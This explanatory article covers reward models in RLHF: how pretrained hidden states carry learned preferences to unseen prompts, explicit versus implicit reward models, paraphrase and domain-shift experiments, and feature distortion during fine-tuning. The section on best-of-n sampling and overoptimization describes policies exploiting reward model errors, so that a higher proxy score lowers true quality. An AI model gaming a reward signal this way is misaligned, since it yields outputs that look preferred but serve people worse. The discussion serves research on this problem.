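# How pretrained language model representations shape reward model generalization to unseen prompts

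## Reward models, hidden states and unseen prompts

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers build reward models because human judgment is slow and costly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a language model into an assistant, people compare a limited number of response pairs, and the reward model learns from their choices. Its scores then replace human judgments in training a second language model, the policy, on far more responses than people could rate. Annotators have seen almost none of the text that the reward model scores at this stage. Its accuracy on this text depends heavily on how the network represents text internally, which it mostly learned during pretraining, before it was trained on any human comparisons.

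### From base model to reward model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, a stack of layers computes a vector called the hidden state, usually a few thousand numbers long, and a final layer converts it into a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts all the layers until the predictions fit a very large body of text, and developers often then train the model further on instructions and good answers. The result is the base model. Its hidden states have to encode many properties of a text, such as its language, subject, register and how far its argument has progressed, because good predictions depend on them. These encoded properties are the pretrained features.

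Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a study of preference training at large scale, describe the usual conversion. The developer removes the layer that predicts words and puts in its place a linear layer, the reward head, which maps the hidden state of the last token to one number:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The last token is the natural place to take the score from because each hidden state in these networks depends only on the tokens up to its position, so only the last one depends on the whole prompt and response.

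The reward head has one weight for each entry of the hidden state, so it has thousands of weights, while the base model has billions. It usually starts from random values, as Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) note in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. At the start of preference training, every difference the model can detect between two responses therefore comes from the base model, and the head has not yet learned which of those differences matter to people. Training normally adjusts the head and the layers beneath it together. A model of this design is an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model has no reward head and calculates reward from how much more probable a response is under a language model than under a reference model.

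### The Bradley-Terry loss

The training data consist of triples: a prompt x, the response y₁ that an annotator chose, and the response y₂ that the annotator rejected. The model scores the two responses separately. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a predicted probability that people prefer y₁:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

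The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.5 and the rejected one 1.5. The gap is 1 and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people would pick the chosen response 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all triples.

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss |
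|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The gradient that moves a pair's two scores apart has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct preference. This is 0.73 for a pair ranked wrongly by one point and 0.05 for a pair ranked correctly by three points. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or barely separates.

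The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning, and the loss alone gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts. With a linear head, the constant b also cancels, and the score difference is w · (h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states for the two responses.

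*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave to three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one scored 4.48. A copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the physics wrong, scored 4.47. The same wrong sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a 50.2% probability that the model prefers the correct answer to the one-word corruption, and a 54.5% probability that it prefers the longer wrong answer to the correct one.

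### How little the comparisons cover

Preference datasets are small compared with the range of prompts users write. Wang and colleagues worked with sets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human preference pairs, and reached 15 million only by using votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, in place of paid annotation. The number of pairs can also overstate the number of prompts. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) constructed 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts by sampling 600 responses to each and pairing them off. A reward model can learn a lot from such a dataset about what makes one answer to a familiar prompt better than another, but the dataset covers only those 1,000 prompts. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) say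 that reward models ordinarily encounter inputs outside their training data because people ask questions unlike most of those the models trained on.

In the theoretical part of their paper, Aouad and colleagues assume that each possible response has a quality drawn independently of the others. This is a limiting case in which learning about one response reveals nothing about another. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best guess for any other response remains the prior average. Actual reward models do generalize to some extent, because the base model gives related texts related hidden states. A weight that the head learned on one pair then applies to every text with the same feature.

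### Three kinds of novelty

Unseen prompts differ least from the training prompts when they come from the same source. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of pairwise comparisons, and held out 8,000 other pairs for evaluation. The prompts in such a held-out set are new, but their topics, style and the origin of their responses follow the same pattern as in training. Researchers call this in-distribution evaluation, and they describe anything that departs from the pattern as out of distribution.

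Domain shift is a change in the subject or task of the prompts. In an extreme example, Wang and colleagues trained one model only on StackExchange's mathematics board and tested it on general chat, programming and safety prompts.

A wording shift changes how a response is written but keeps its meaning. Paraphrase and translation are clear examples. Style changes also count, such as lengthening an answer or adding Markdown headings and bullet points. The boundary is slightly unclear, since a longer answer seldom has exactly the same meaning as the short one.

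Prompts and responses can also shift separately. To separate their effects on accuracy, LeVine and colleagues took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses, or both into French, Spanish and German. In deployment, the different kinds of novelty occur together. RLHF adds to them because the policy changes during training and writes kinds of responses that the reward model never trained on, even when the prompts are familiar.

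### Accuracy, best-of-n sampling and overoptimization

The most common measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test triples in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap, so the example above, with scores of 4.48 and 4.47, counts as a full success. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling for several older sets of human comparisons at 60 to 70%, because annotators often disagree. An accuracy of 68% may therefore be close to the limit on one of these sets but poor on a test set with less disagreement.

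Accuracy describes a reward model at rest. In use, something selects for high scores, and the simplest such procedure is best-of-n sampling:

1. The policy generates n responses to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores each of them.
3. The system outputs the response with the highest score.

RLHF changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Best-of-n sampling and RLHF both shift the distribution of responses, and the shift is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀, this is the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over responses drawn from π. If the policy has not changed, the divergence is zero. If every response the new policy produces is twice as probable as before, it is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n sampling, the standard closed-form formula is log n − (n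 − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 nats for 1,000. In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near the region where the scores are reliable.

Selection finds a reward model's errors as readily as its insights. A response can come top because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the more candidates there are, the more chances the second kind has. Overoptimization is the point at which raising the score further lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of it. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment. This gold reward model labeled the comparisons, smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on those labels,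 and the researchers then optimized against a proxy and watched the gold score. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score fitted this curve:

R(d) = d (α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy's size and data. The gold score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. At d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak, best-of-n sampling does no better than a single draw.

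Random error alone would not produce the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score that equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, the gold score rises by a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain (half, if the noise and the gold score have equal variance), so it keeps growing, but more slowly. Since the gold score eventually fell in their experiments, the proxies' errors must not have followed this pattern. Errors that grow on responses far from the training data would be consistent with the fall, though the curve alone does not establish that cause.

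They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a sound measure of distance only within one method.

How far a policy can usefully move depends on the preference data. In a newer theoretical model by Aouad and colleagues, the attainable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A hundredfold increase in comparisons therefore adds only about 4.6 nats to the useful KL budget. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the predicted curve accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. This fit supports the shape of the curve, but it is weaker evidence for the model's assumption that responses have nothing in common,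 since other assumptions could lead to a similar curve.

### The recurring test sets

Six public test sets account for most of the evidence on how reward models generalize.

- RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 triples in four sections: chat, hard chat (trick questions and subtly wrong answers), safety and reasoning.
- RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) present in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six domains, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and in five of the domains the model must pick one correct response out of four, so that chance is 25%.
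- RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and presents every right and wrong response in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown), which allows nine comparisons per prompt.
- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, and combines 16,038 human votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts that each have 32 responses of checkable correctness.
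- HHH-Alignment is a set of about 200 comparisons on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other matters, which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote by hand for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*.
- MT-Bench, from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, with about 3,000 expert votes on models' answers.

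The newer sets remain in use: *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) relies on RewardBench 2 and PPE, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) on RM-Bench.

Whether any of the six sets is out of distribution depends on the reward model's training data. Yang and colleagues count HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench as out of distribution because the prompts and responses differ from those in Unified-Feedback, which they used for training. For a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the human half of PPE would only be new prompts from the same source. The sets also overlap. RewardBench took some of its chat pairs from MT-Bench, and both RewardBench and RM-Bench draw code problems from HumanEvalPack, so good results on two of these sets can come partly from the same material. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty widely used evaluations of language models and removed this kind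 of overlap, but finding out whether a given reward model has trained on similar conversations requires checking its own training data.

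## How similarity between hidden states carries a preference to new text

If the layers beneath the reward head stay fixed during training, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect of one training pair on the score of any other text. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived this effect in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* and used it to explain why explicit reward models usually generalize better to new wording than implicit ones, even when both start from the same base model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss.

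### The effect of one training step

In a training pair, the chosen response has hidden state h₁ and the rejected response has hidden state h₂. Only the head's weights w can change.

1. The Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is −log σ(w · (h₁ − h₂)).
2. The gradient of this loss with respect to w is −g(h₁ − h₂). The factor g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong preference.
3. Gradient descent moves w a small distance against the gradient. With a learning rate of η, the new weights are w + ηg(h₁ − h₂).
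4. An unseen text with the hidden state h scored w · h + b before the step. Its score changes by

Δr = ηg × h · (h₁ − h₂)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Since ηg is the same positive number for every text, the inner product alone determines which scores rise or fall, and by how much relative to each other. A text's score rises if its hidden state has a larger inner product with the chosen response's hidden state than with the rejected response's. The wording of the responses affects these changes only through the hidden states that the base model computes from it.

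Two dimensions are enough to see this at work. Suppose the chosen and rejected hidden states differ by (1, 0.2), and ηg is 0.05.

| Unseen text | Hidden state | Inner product with (1, 0.2) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.92 | +0.046 |
| B | (−0.8, 0.1) | −0.8 + 0.02 = −0.78 | −0.039 |

A single training step on a different pair has moved A ahead of B by 0.085. A and B don't need to share any words, or even a language, with the training pair, as long as the base model places A on the chosen side.

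A training step changes the score gap between two responses to the same new prompt by ηg times the inner product of the new pair's hidden-state difference and the training pair's difference, h₁ − h₂. Anything the two training responses' hidden states have in common cancels in h₁ − h₂, including any component that encodes only the subject of the prompt. A preference learned on a question about cooking can therefore carry over to a question about tax law if good and bad answers differ in a similar direction in both cases. However, h₁ − h₂ also contains everything else that separates the two training responses, so if the chosen response is both more accurate and longer, the step rewards both properties.

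### From one step to a trained head

Each further step adds a multiple of some pair's difference to the weights, so after training w equals its random starting value plus a weighted sum of the differences h₁ − h₂ from the training pairs. The score of a new text is then its score under the starting weights plus a weighted sum of the inner products of its hidden state with those differences. If no training pair differs in some direction, w keeps its random starting value in that direction, and the training comparisons don't affect how the model ranks two new responses that differ only in that direction.

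Razin and colleagues prove which unseen pairs an explicit reward model ranks correctly if training goes on for long enough. Their theorem uses the max-margin separator, w*, which is the shortest vector that satisfies

w* · (h₁ − h₂) ≥ 1 for every training pair

The separator w* points in the direction that makes the least clear-cut training pair as clear-cut as possible. The theorem guarantees that, after some finite number of steps, the explicit model correctly ranks every pair in a finite test set that w* ranks correctly. The proof uses a result from Soudry and colleagues (2018) that, in logistic regression on separable data, gradient descent turns the weights toward this separator whatever their starting values.

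In the same example, if (1, 0.2) is the only training difference, w* points in the same direction. If the better and worse responses in an unseen pair differ by (0.5, 0.8), the inner product with (1, 0.2) is 0.66, so the guarantee covers this pair. If a second training pair with a difference of (0, −1) is added, the shortest vector that satisfies both constraints is (1.2, −1). Its inner product with (0.5, 0.8) is −0.2, so the model will eventually rank the unseen pair wrongly, although it ranks both training pairs correctly and the hidden states have not changed.

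The theorem has several assumptions:

- The hidden states stay fixed, so that training changes only the head.
- Each response, in training and in testing, is a single token.
- Some setting of the weights ranks every training pair correctly. A dataset in which two annotators gave opposite labels to the same pair breaks this condition.
- The learning rate stays below a bound that depends on the length of the hidden-state vectors.

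The one-token assumption is needed only for the comparison with implicit models, and the half of the proof that concerns explicit models does not use it. A more practical limitation is that the theorem does not specify how many training steps are enough, while reward models often train for only one or a few passes through the data. The guarantee also applies only if the base model's hidden states separate good answers from bad ones along directions that the training pairs also use.

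### Implicit reward models and the exact tokens

In symbols, the reward of an implicit reward model is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the language model being trained, π₀ is the reference model, normally a copy of π from before preference training, and β is a positive constant. This reward comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained language model can also score responses. Because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the reward is a sum with one term per token, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) shows. Each term measures how much more probable that exact token has become in its context.

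Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of a difference between the two designs in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds on three preference datasets, using three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested each on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs the two were about even, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the runs. On the other datasets it was ahead in over 90%, and the implicit models trailed by 3% on average and by 7% at most. Lin and colleagues also ran two further rounds of DPO on a model's own responses, labeled by one or the other reward model. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

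The explanation that Razin and colleagues offer again starts from one training step with fixed hidden states. In an implicit model, the trainable part is the unembedding matrix, the language model's final layer, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The change in a new response's reward is now a double sum that matches every token of the new response with every token of the chosen response, minus the same sum for the rejected response. Each term is the inner product of the hidden states just before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient ρ:

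ρ = (1 if the two tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − p₁ − p₂ + s

In this formula, p₁ is the probability of the new token in the training token's context, and p₂ is the probability of the training token in the new token's context. The last term, s, measures how much the two contexts predict the same tokens. It is the sum, over the vocabulary, of the product of each token's probabilities in the two contexts. The whole expression is multiplied by ηgβ² and is accurate only for small learning rates, whereas the explicit formula is exact.

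When the two tokens are identical, ρ is positive, and similar hidden states raise the reward of the new response, as they do in an explicit model. When the tokens differ, ρ can be negative, most likely when each token could naturally replace the other, as with synonyms. When ρ is negative, the more similar the hidden states are, the more they lower the new response's reward.

A one-word example shows the reversal. Suppose the language model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.4 each after a prompt, and "no" and "never" 0.1 each. In one training step, "yes" is the preferred response to this prompt and "no" is the rejected one. All four words follow the same prompt, so they share a context, and s is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34.

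| Word | ρ with the chosen "yes" | ρ with the rejected "no" | Change in reward, before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.54 | −0.16 | +0.70 |
| no | −0.16 | 1.14 | −1.30 |
| certainly | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| never | −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.30 |

"Certainly" loses reward even though it means the same as the chosen answer, "yes". The probabilities must add up to 1, so part of the increase for "yes" comes from the words that could have replaced it. "Never" loses exactly as much reward as "certainly", so the model can't distinguish between the two unseen words.

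The second half of the theorem generalizes this tie. With fixed hidden states and one-token responses, an implicit reward model is exactly 50% accurate on any test set whose response tokens never occurred as responses in training, however long it trains and however good its hidden states are. Training doesn't change those tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix, and normalizing the probabilities shifts both rewards equally, so they stay tied. Razin and colleagues contrast this with Im and Li (2025), who proved under similar conditions that implicit models can generalize well to unseen prompts when the possible responses stay the same, so the weakness concerns new responses more than new prompts.

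With longer responses, the contexts differ, so the two shifts no longer cancel. Because the rejected sum enters with a minus sign, a paraphrase of a chosen response can lose reward while a paraphrase of a rejected response gains it. Accuracy can then fall below chance.

### A test with paraphrases

Razin and colleagues looked for this reversal in a small controlled experiment. The prompts, 80 for training and 40 for testing, came from the Persona dataset and ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. Chosen responses expressed agreement ("In my view, the answer is yes") and rejected ones disagreement ("My judgement: never"), with four handwritten versions of each. The paraphrases kept the meaning but changed the words, for example "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models from four base models of 1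 to 1.5 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each.

| Responses | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training and test | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1 | 0.019 |

A model that had learned nothing about the paraphrases would score about 0.5. The implicit models scored 0.02, which means they systematically preferred disagreement, the opposite of what they had learned, including on the training prompts. Results were similar at higher and lower learning rates and values of β.

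Another test checked whether the base model's geometry could account for the explicit models' perfect score. A max-margin separator, calculated from the base model's hidden states for the original responses before any preference training, was applied to the paraphrased pairs. It ranked all of them correctly in the instruction-tuned base models and roughly 97% in the others. The pretrained features already contained the information needed to recognize "certainly" as agreement, in a direction that could be found from the training pairs.

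The test is deliberately easy for the explicit design. Agreement is always the right answer, so the models can ignore the prompt and only need to recognize one distinction that any competent language model encodes. The test demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but it cannot measure the size of the effect on ordinary data.

### Wording shifts and domain shifts

For more realistic data, Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset in which GPT-4 chose the preferred responses. They used six instruction-tuned base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with three seeds each. To create wording shifts, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase 200 held-out pairs or translate the responses into French and Spanish. They read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept their meaning. For domain shifts, they used code and math problems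 from RewardBench, as well as RewardMATH, a separate set of right and wrong math solutions. In a second experiment, they reversed the direction of the domain shift by training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH.

| Training data | Test data | Type of shift | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | None | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased | Wording | 68.7% | 57.9% |
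| UltraFeedback | French | Wording | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Spanish | Wording | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | Domain | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | None | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | Wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
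| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, held out | Domain | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit models do better under every wording shift. On the paraphrases, they do better in all 18 comparisons between models with the same starting point. They also lead by more than 10 points on the held-out chat pairs. Razin and colleagues extend the explanation to this result because new responses to similar questions resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words.

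The paper's description of the explicit models as "robust" calls for some caution. On the chat data, they are more accurate than the implicit models throughout, but they lose about as much accuracy under paraphrasing (6.5 points against 6.7) and more under translation. The gap is much larger on RewardBench mathematics, where the explicit models score 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5% after training on RewardMATH. However, that test set is a separate collection of solutions, so treating it as a pure change of wording is a judgment call.

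Explicit reward models lose their advantage under domain shift. After training on chat, they score close to chance on RewardBench mathematics, while the implicit models reach 73.7%. The implicit models are also better at code, whether trained on chat or mathematics. After training on mathematics, both kinds score slightly below 50% on chat, so learning to prefer correct solutions did not help either kind judge chat responses. This fits the formula, which carries a preference to new text only to the extent that the differences between good and bad responses keep a similar direction. The formula does not explain why implicit models are better at code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

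Lin and colleagues found a different pattern on the same kind of material. With a 2-billion-parameter base model trained on UltraFeedback, their explicit reward model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code, and the implicit one scored 71.7%. When they trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the implicit model did better, scoring 73.6% to the explicit model's 62.0%. They used different base models and far more training pairs than the 2,000 in the later experiment, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Across the two papers, neither design has a dependable advantage when the domain changes, so the case for explicit models rests on how they handle changes in wording.

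### Is generation harder than verification?

Before the token-based account, a more intuitive explanation for the weakness of implicit reward models was that they have a harder task than explicit ones. An implicit reward model is also a text generator, and raising a response's reward means raising its probability. For many problems, producing a correct answer is harder than checking one. An implicit model therefore seems to need to learn to generate good answers, while an explicit model only has to recognize them.

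Razin and colleagues show that a model can be a perfect verifier and still rarely generate a correct response. Their construction multiplies the reference model's probability of every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. Every correct response then has a reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, which makes the new model a perfect verifier. But its total probability of generating a correct response is at most e^(δ/β) times the reference model's. If β is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, that factor is about 7.4, so a reference model that finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts would become a perfect verifier that finds one at most about 7.4 times in a billion.

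The proof shows that such a model exists, but not whether training would produce one. An experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. Each prompt described a network of ten points, the chosen response was a valid cycle, and the rejected response was an invalid one. After training on 1,000 examples with a 1-billion-parameter base model, the explicit reward model reached 98.0% accuracy on new networks and the implicit one reached 99.3%. The implicit model produced no valid cycles when asked to generate one for each network in the training and test sets.

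This rules out the claim that an implicit model must learn to generate before it can verify. According to Razin and colleagues, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* makes a related but different argument about policies, attributing DPO's weaker results, compared with RLHF, to the gap between generating and verifying. They accept that the gap may affect the policies the two methods produce, and dispute only that it explains how accurately the reward models rank responses.

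They also tested two smaller differences between the designs, using their largest base model. An implicit model depends on the hidden states in the middle of a response, which may not reflect the response's full meaning, so they built an explicit model that reads the average of all the response's hidden states. An implicit model also subtracts the reference model's log probability, so they built an implicit model without this subtraction. Neither change altered the overall pattern.

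A third kind of reward model scores a response by the probability of the word "Yes" when the language model is asked whether the response is correct. Like an implicit model, it has no reward head and uses the unembedding matrix. However, the score is the probability of one fixed word after the whole response, so the response's own tokens affect it only through the hidden state. After training on UltraFeedback, this model averaged 66.6% under the wording shifts, compared with 66.5% for models with a reward head and 60.2% for implicit models. This suggests that the linear head is not the source of explicit models' advantage.

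Noise may also play a part. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which implicit rewards for individual tokens fit the training data as well as explicit ones but often generalize poorly. It attributes this to the high variance that comes from dividing the credit for a single outcome among many tokens. That explanation is compatible with the dependence on exact words, but Razin and colleagues did not design their experiments to measure this variance.

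### When the whole network trains

The derivation holds the hidden states fixed, but developers normally train the layers beneath the head too. Razin and colleagues defend the assumption partly by pointing out that some reward models perform competitively with those layers frozen. For a fully trained model, a more general formula applies, again for small learning rates:

Δr ≈ ηg × ∇r(new) · (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected))

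Here ∇r is the gradient of a text's score with respect to all of the model's parameters. The head's share of this inner product equals the earlier formula. The lower layers add terms that depend on how changing those layers would move each text's hidden state. In an explicit model, these terms also grow with the size of the head's weights, so they matter least when the head starts close to zero and can matter more as training proceeds.

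Razin and colleagues acknowledge the additional terms but say these are hard to interpret because they depend on the network's architecture. They trained every parameter in all their experiments, and the results still matched what the fixed-state analysis predicts about wording. They conclude that the additional terms do not cancel the mechanism.

The reply is convincing for the Persona test, where a separator computed from the untrained hidden states predicted the fully trained models' rankings almost perfectly. It is weaker for realistic data, because the UltraFeedback runs used a learning rate of one in a million and only about 310 updates, which left the hidden states little chance to change. Longer training on hundreds of thousands of pairs could change them more, and fine-tuning sometimes damages the pretrained features the argument relies on.

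Even in these short runs, the explicit models lost 6.5 points on paraphrases that nearly always preserved the meaning. The base models' hidden states may already have depended partly on wording, or preference training may have made them more dependent on it. Training only the head on the same 2,000 pairs would help distinguish these explanations, but Razin and colleagues updated the full network in every run.

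## What fine-tuning does to pretrained features, and how to preserve them

When preference training updates the whole network, it changes the hidden states to fit the training comparisons. They may change most for text that resembles the training data, and a head that fits the changed hidden states can then misread those that changed less. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) called this effect feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, a study of image classifiers. Researchers working on reward models later borrowed the idea.

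### Feature distortion in a linear network

Kumar and colleagues analyzed a network simple enough for exact proofs. A matrix B converts an input x into features Bx, and a head v converts the features into a prediction, v · Bx. Pretraining supplies B, while v starts at zero or at random values. Training then adjusts both to reduce the squared error. For one example with the target y, the gradient with respect to B is

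2(v · Bx − y) v xᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by a direction u orthogonal to x gives zero, because xᵀu = 0. If u is orthogonal to every training input, no training step changes Bu. Training therefore changes the features along directions in the training data and leaves those along orthogonal directions at their pretrained values, but the same head is applied to both.

For example, suppose each input has two coordinates, and pretraining has produced a single feature, x₁ + x₂. The correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂), so the feature is already perfect and the head only needs to learn a weight of 2. Every training input has x₂ = 0.

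| Training method | Final head | Final feature | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 2 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| Both together, head starts at 0 | 1.25 | 1.60x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 1.25 |
| Both together, head starts at 3 | 2.91 | 0.69x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2.91 |
| Head first, then both | 2 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 |

The correct output is 2 for both inputs. All four methods fit the training data perfectly, so the training error can't be used to detect that two of them fail on (0, 1). When the head starts at 0, it and the feature's first coefficient both grow, and each supplies part of the required increase. The second coefficient never changes, so the head is too small to produce 2 on (0, 1).

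The damage comes from changing the head and the features at the same time. It does not require large gradients from a random head early in training, since the result holds even for infinitesimally small steps and for a head that starts at zero.

The paper's main theorem puts a lower limit on the error outside the training directions. The limit rises with the distance between the starting head and the ideal one, and falls if the pretrained features were inaccurate. Predictions in directions where the features never change are accurate only if the head comes close to its ideal value. The head can only move that far if the features along the training directions also change a lot, which makes predictions along those directions wrong. The model therefore predicts some inputs poorly whether or not the head gets close to its ideal value. The limit applies at every moment of training, so stopping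 early does not avoid it. The theorem assumes a linear network, nearly correct pretrained features, and test inputs that extend beyond the training directions.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the head alone first and then the whole network. The head already fits well when the second stage begins, so the remaining errors are small and change the features only a little. The researchers tested this on ten datasets of images that differ from the training images, such as photographs when the model had trained on sketches.

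| What training adjusts | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the head beat training all layers on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions are close imitations of their training sets. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point, training all layers reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the head alone.

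On one dataset of animal pictures, training all layers moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear network some features do not move at all. Head-first training moved both by about 0.001. The evidence that head-first training helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that uneven movement explains the whole loss of accuracy.

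### Frozen and tuned reward models

A reward model also has a new head on top of a pretrained network. Yang and colleagues looked for distortion in reward models built on Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. In one version they froze the network and trained only the head, and in the other they trained both. The table gives accuracy at three training set sizes, with the frozen version first in each cell.

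| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback, held out | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2% / 66.1% | 68.8% / 65.1% | 67.6% / 67.7% |
| 40,000 | 63.9% / 68.8% | 68.6% / 70.3% | 68.2% / 69.1% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% / 72.1% | 66.4% / 73.4% | 69.5% / 71.2% |

With 8,000 pairs, tuning the network raised accuracy on familiar material and lowered it on HHH-Alignment, compared with freezing it. Feature distortion predicts this pattern, and Yang and colleagues take it as confirmation, but the evidence is thin. HHH-Alignment has only about 200 comparisons, so the 3.7-point gap is seven or eight comparisons, and each score has a standard error of about three points. The paper reports no error bars for this test, and the two versions score about the same on MT-Bench. The frozen version also had a nonlinear head, while the tuned one had a linear head, so the extra layer may explain part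 of the difference.

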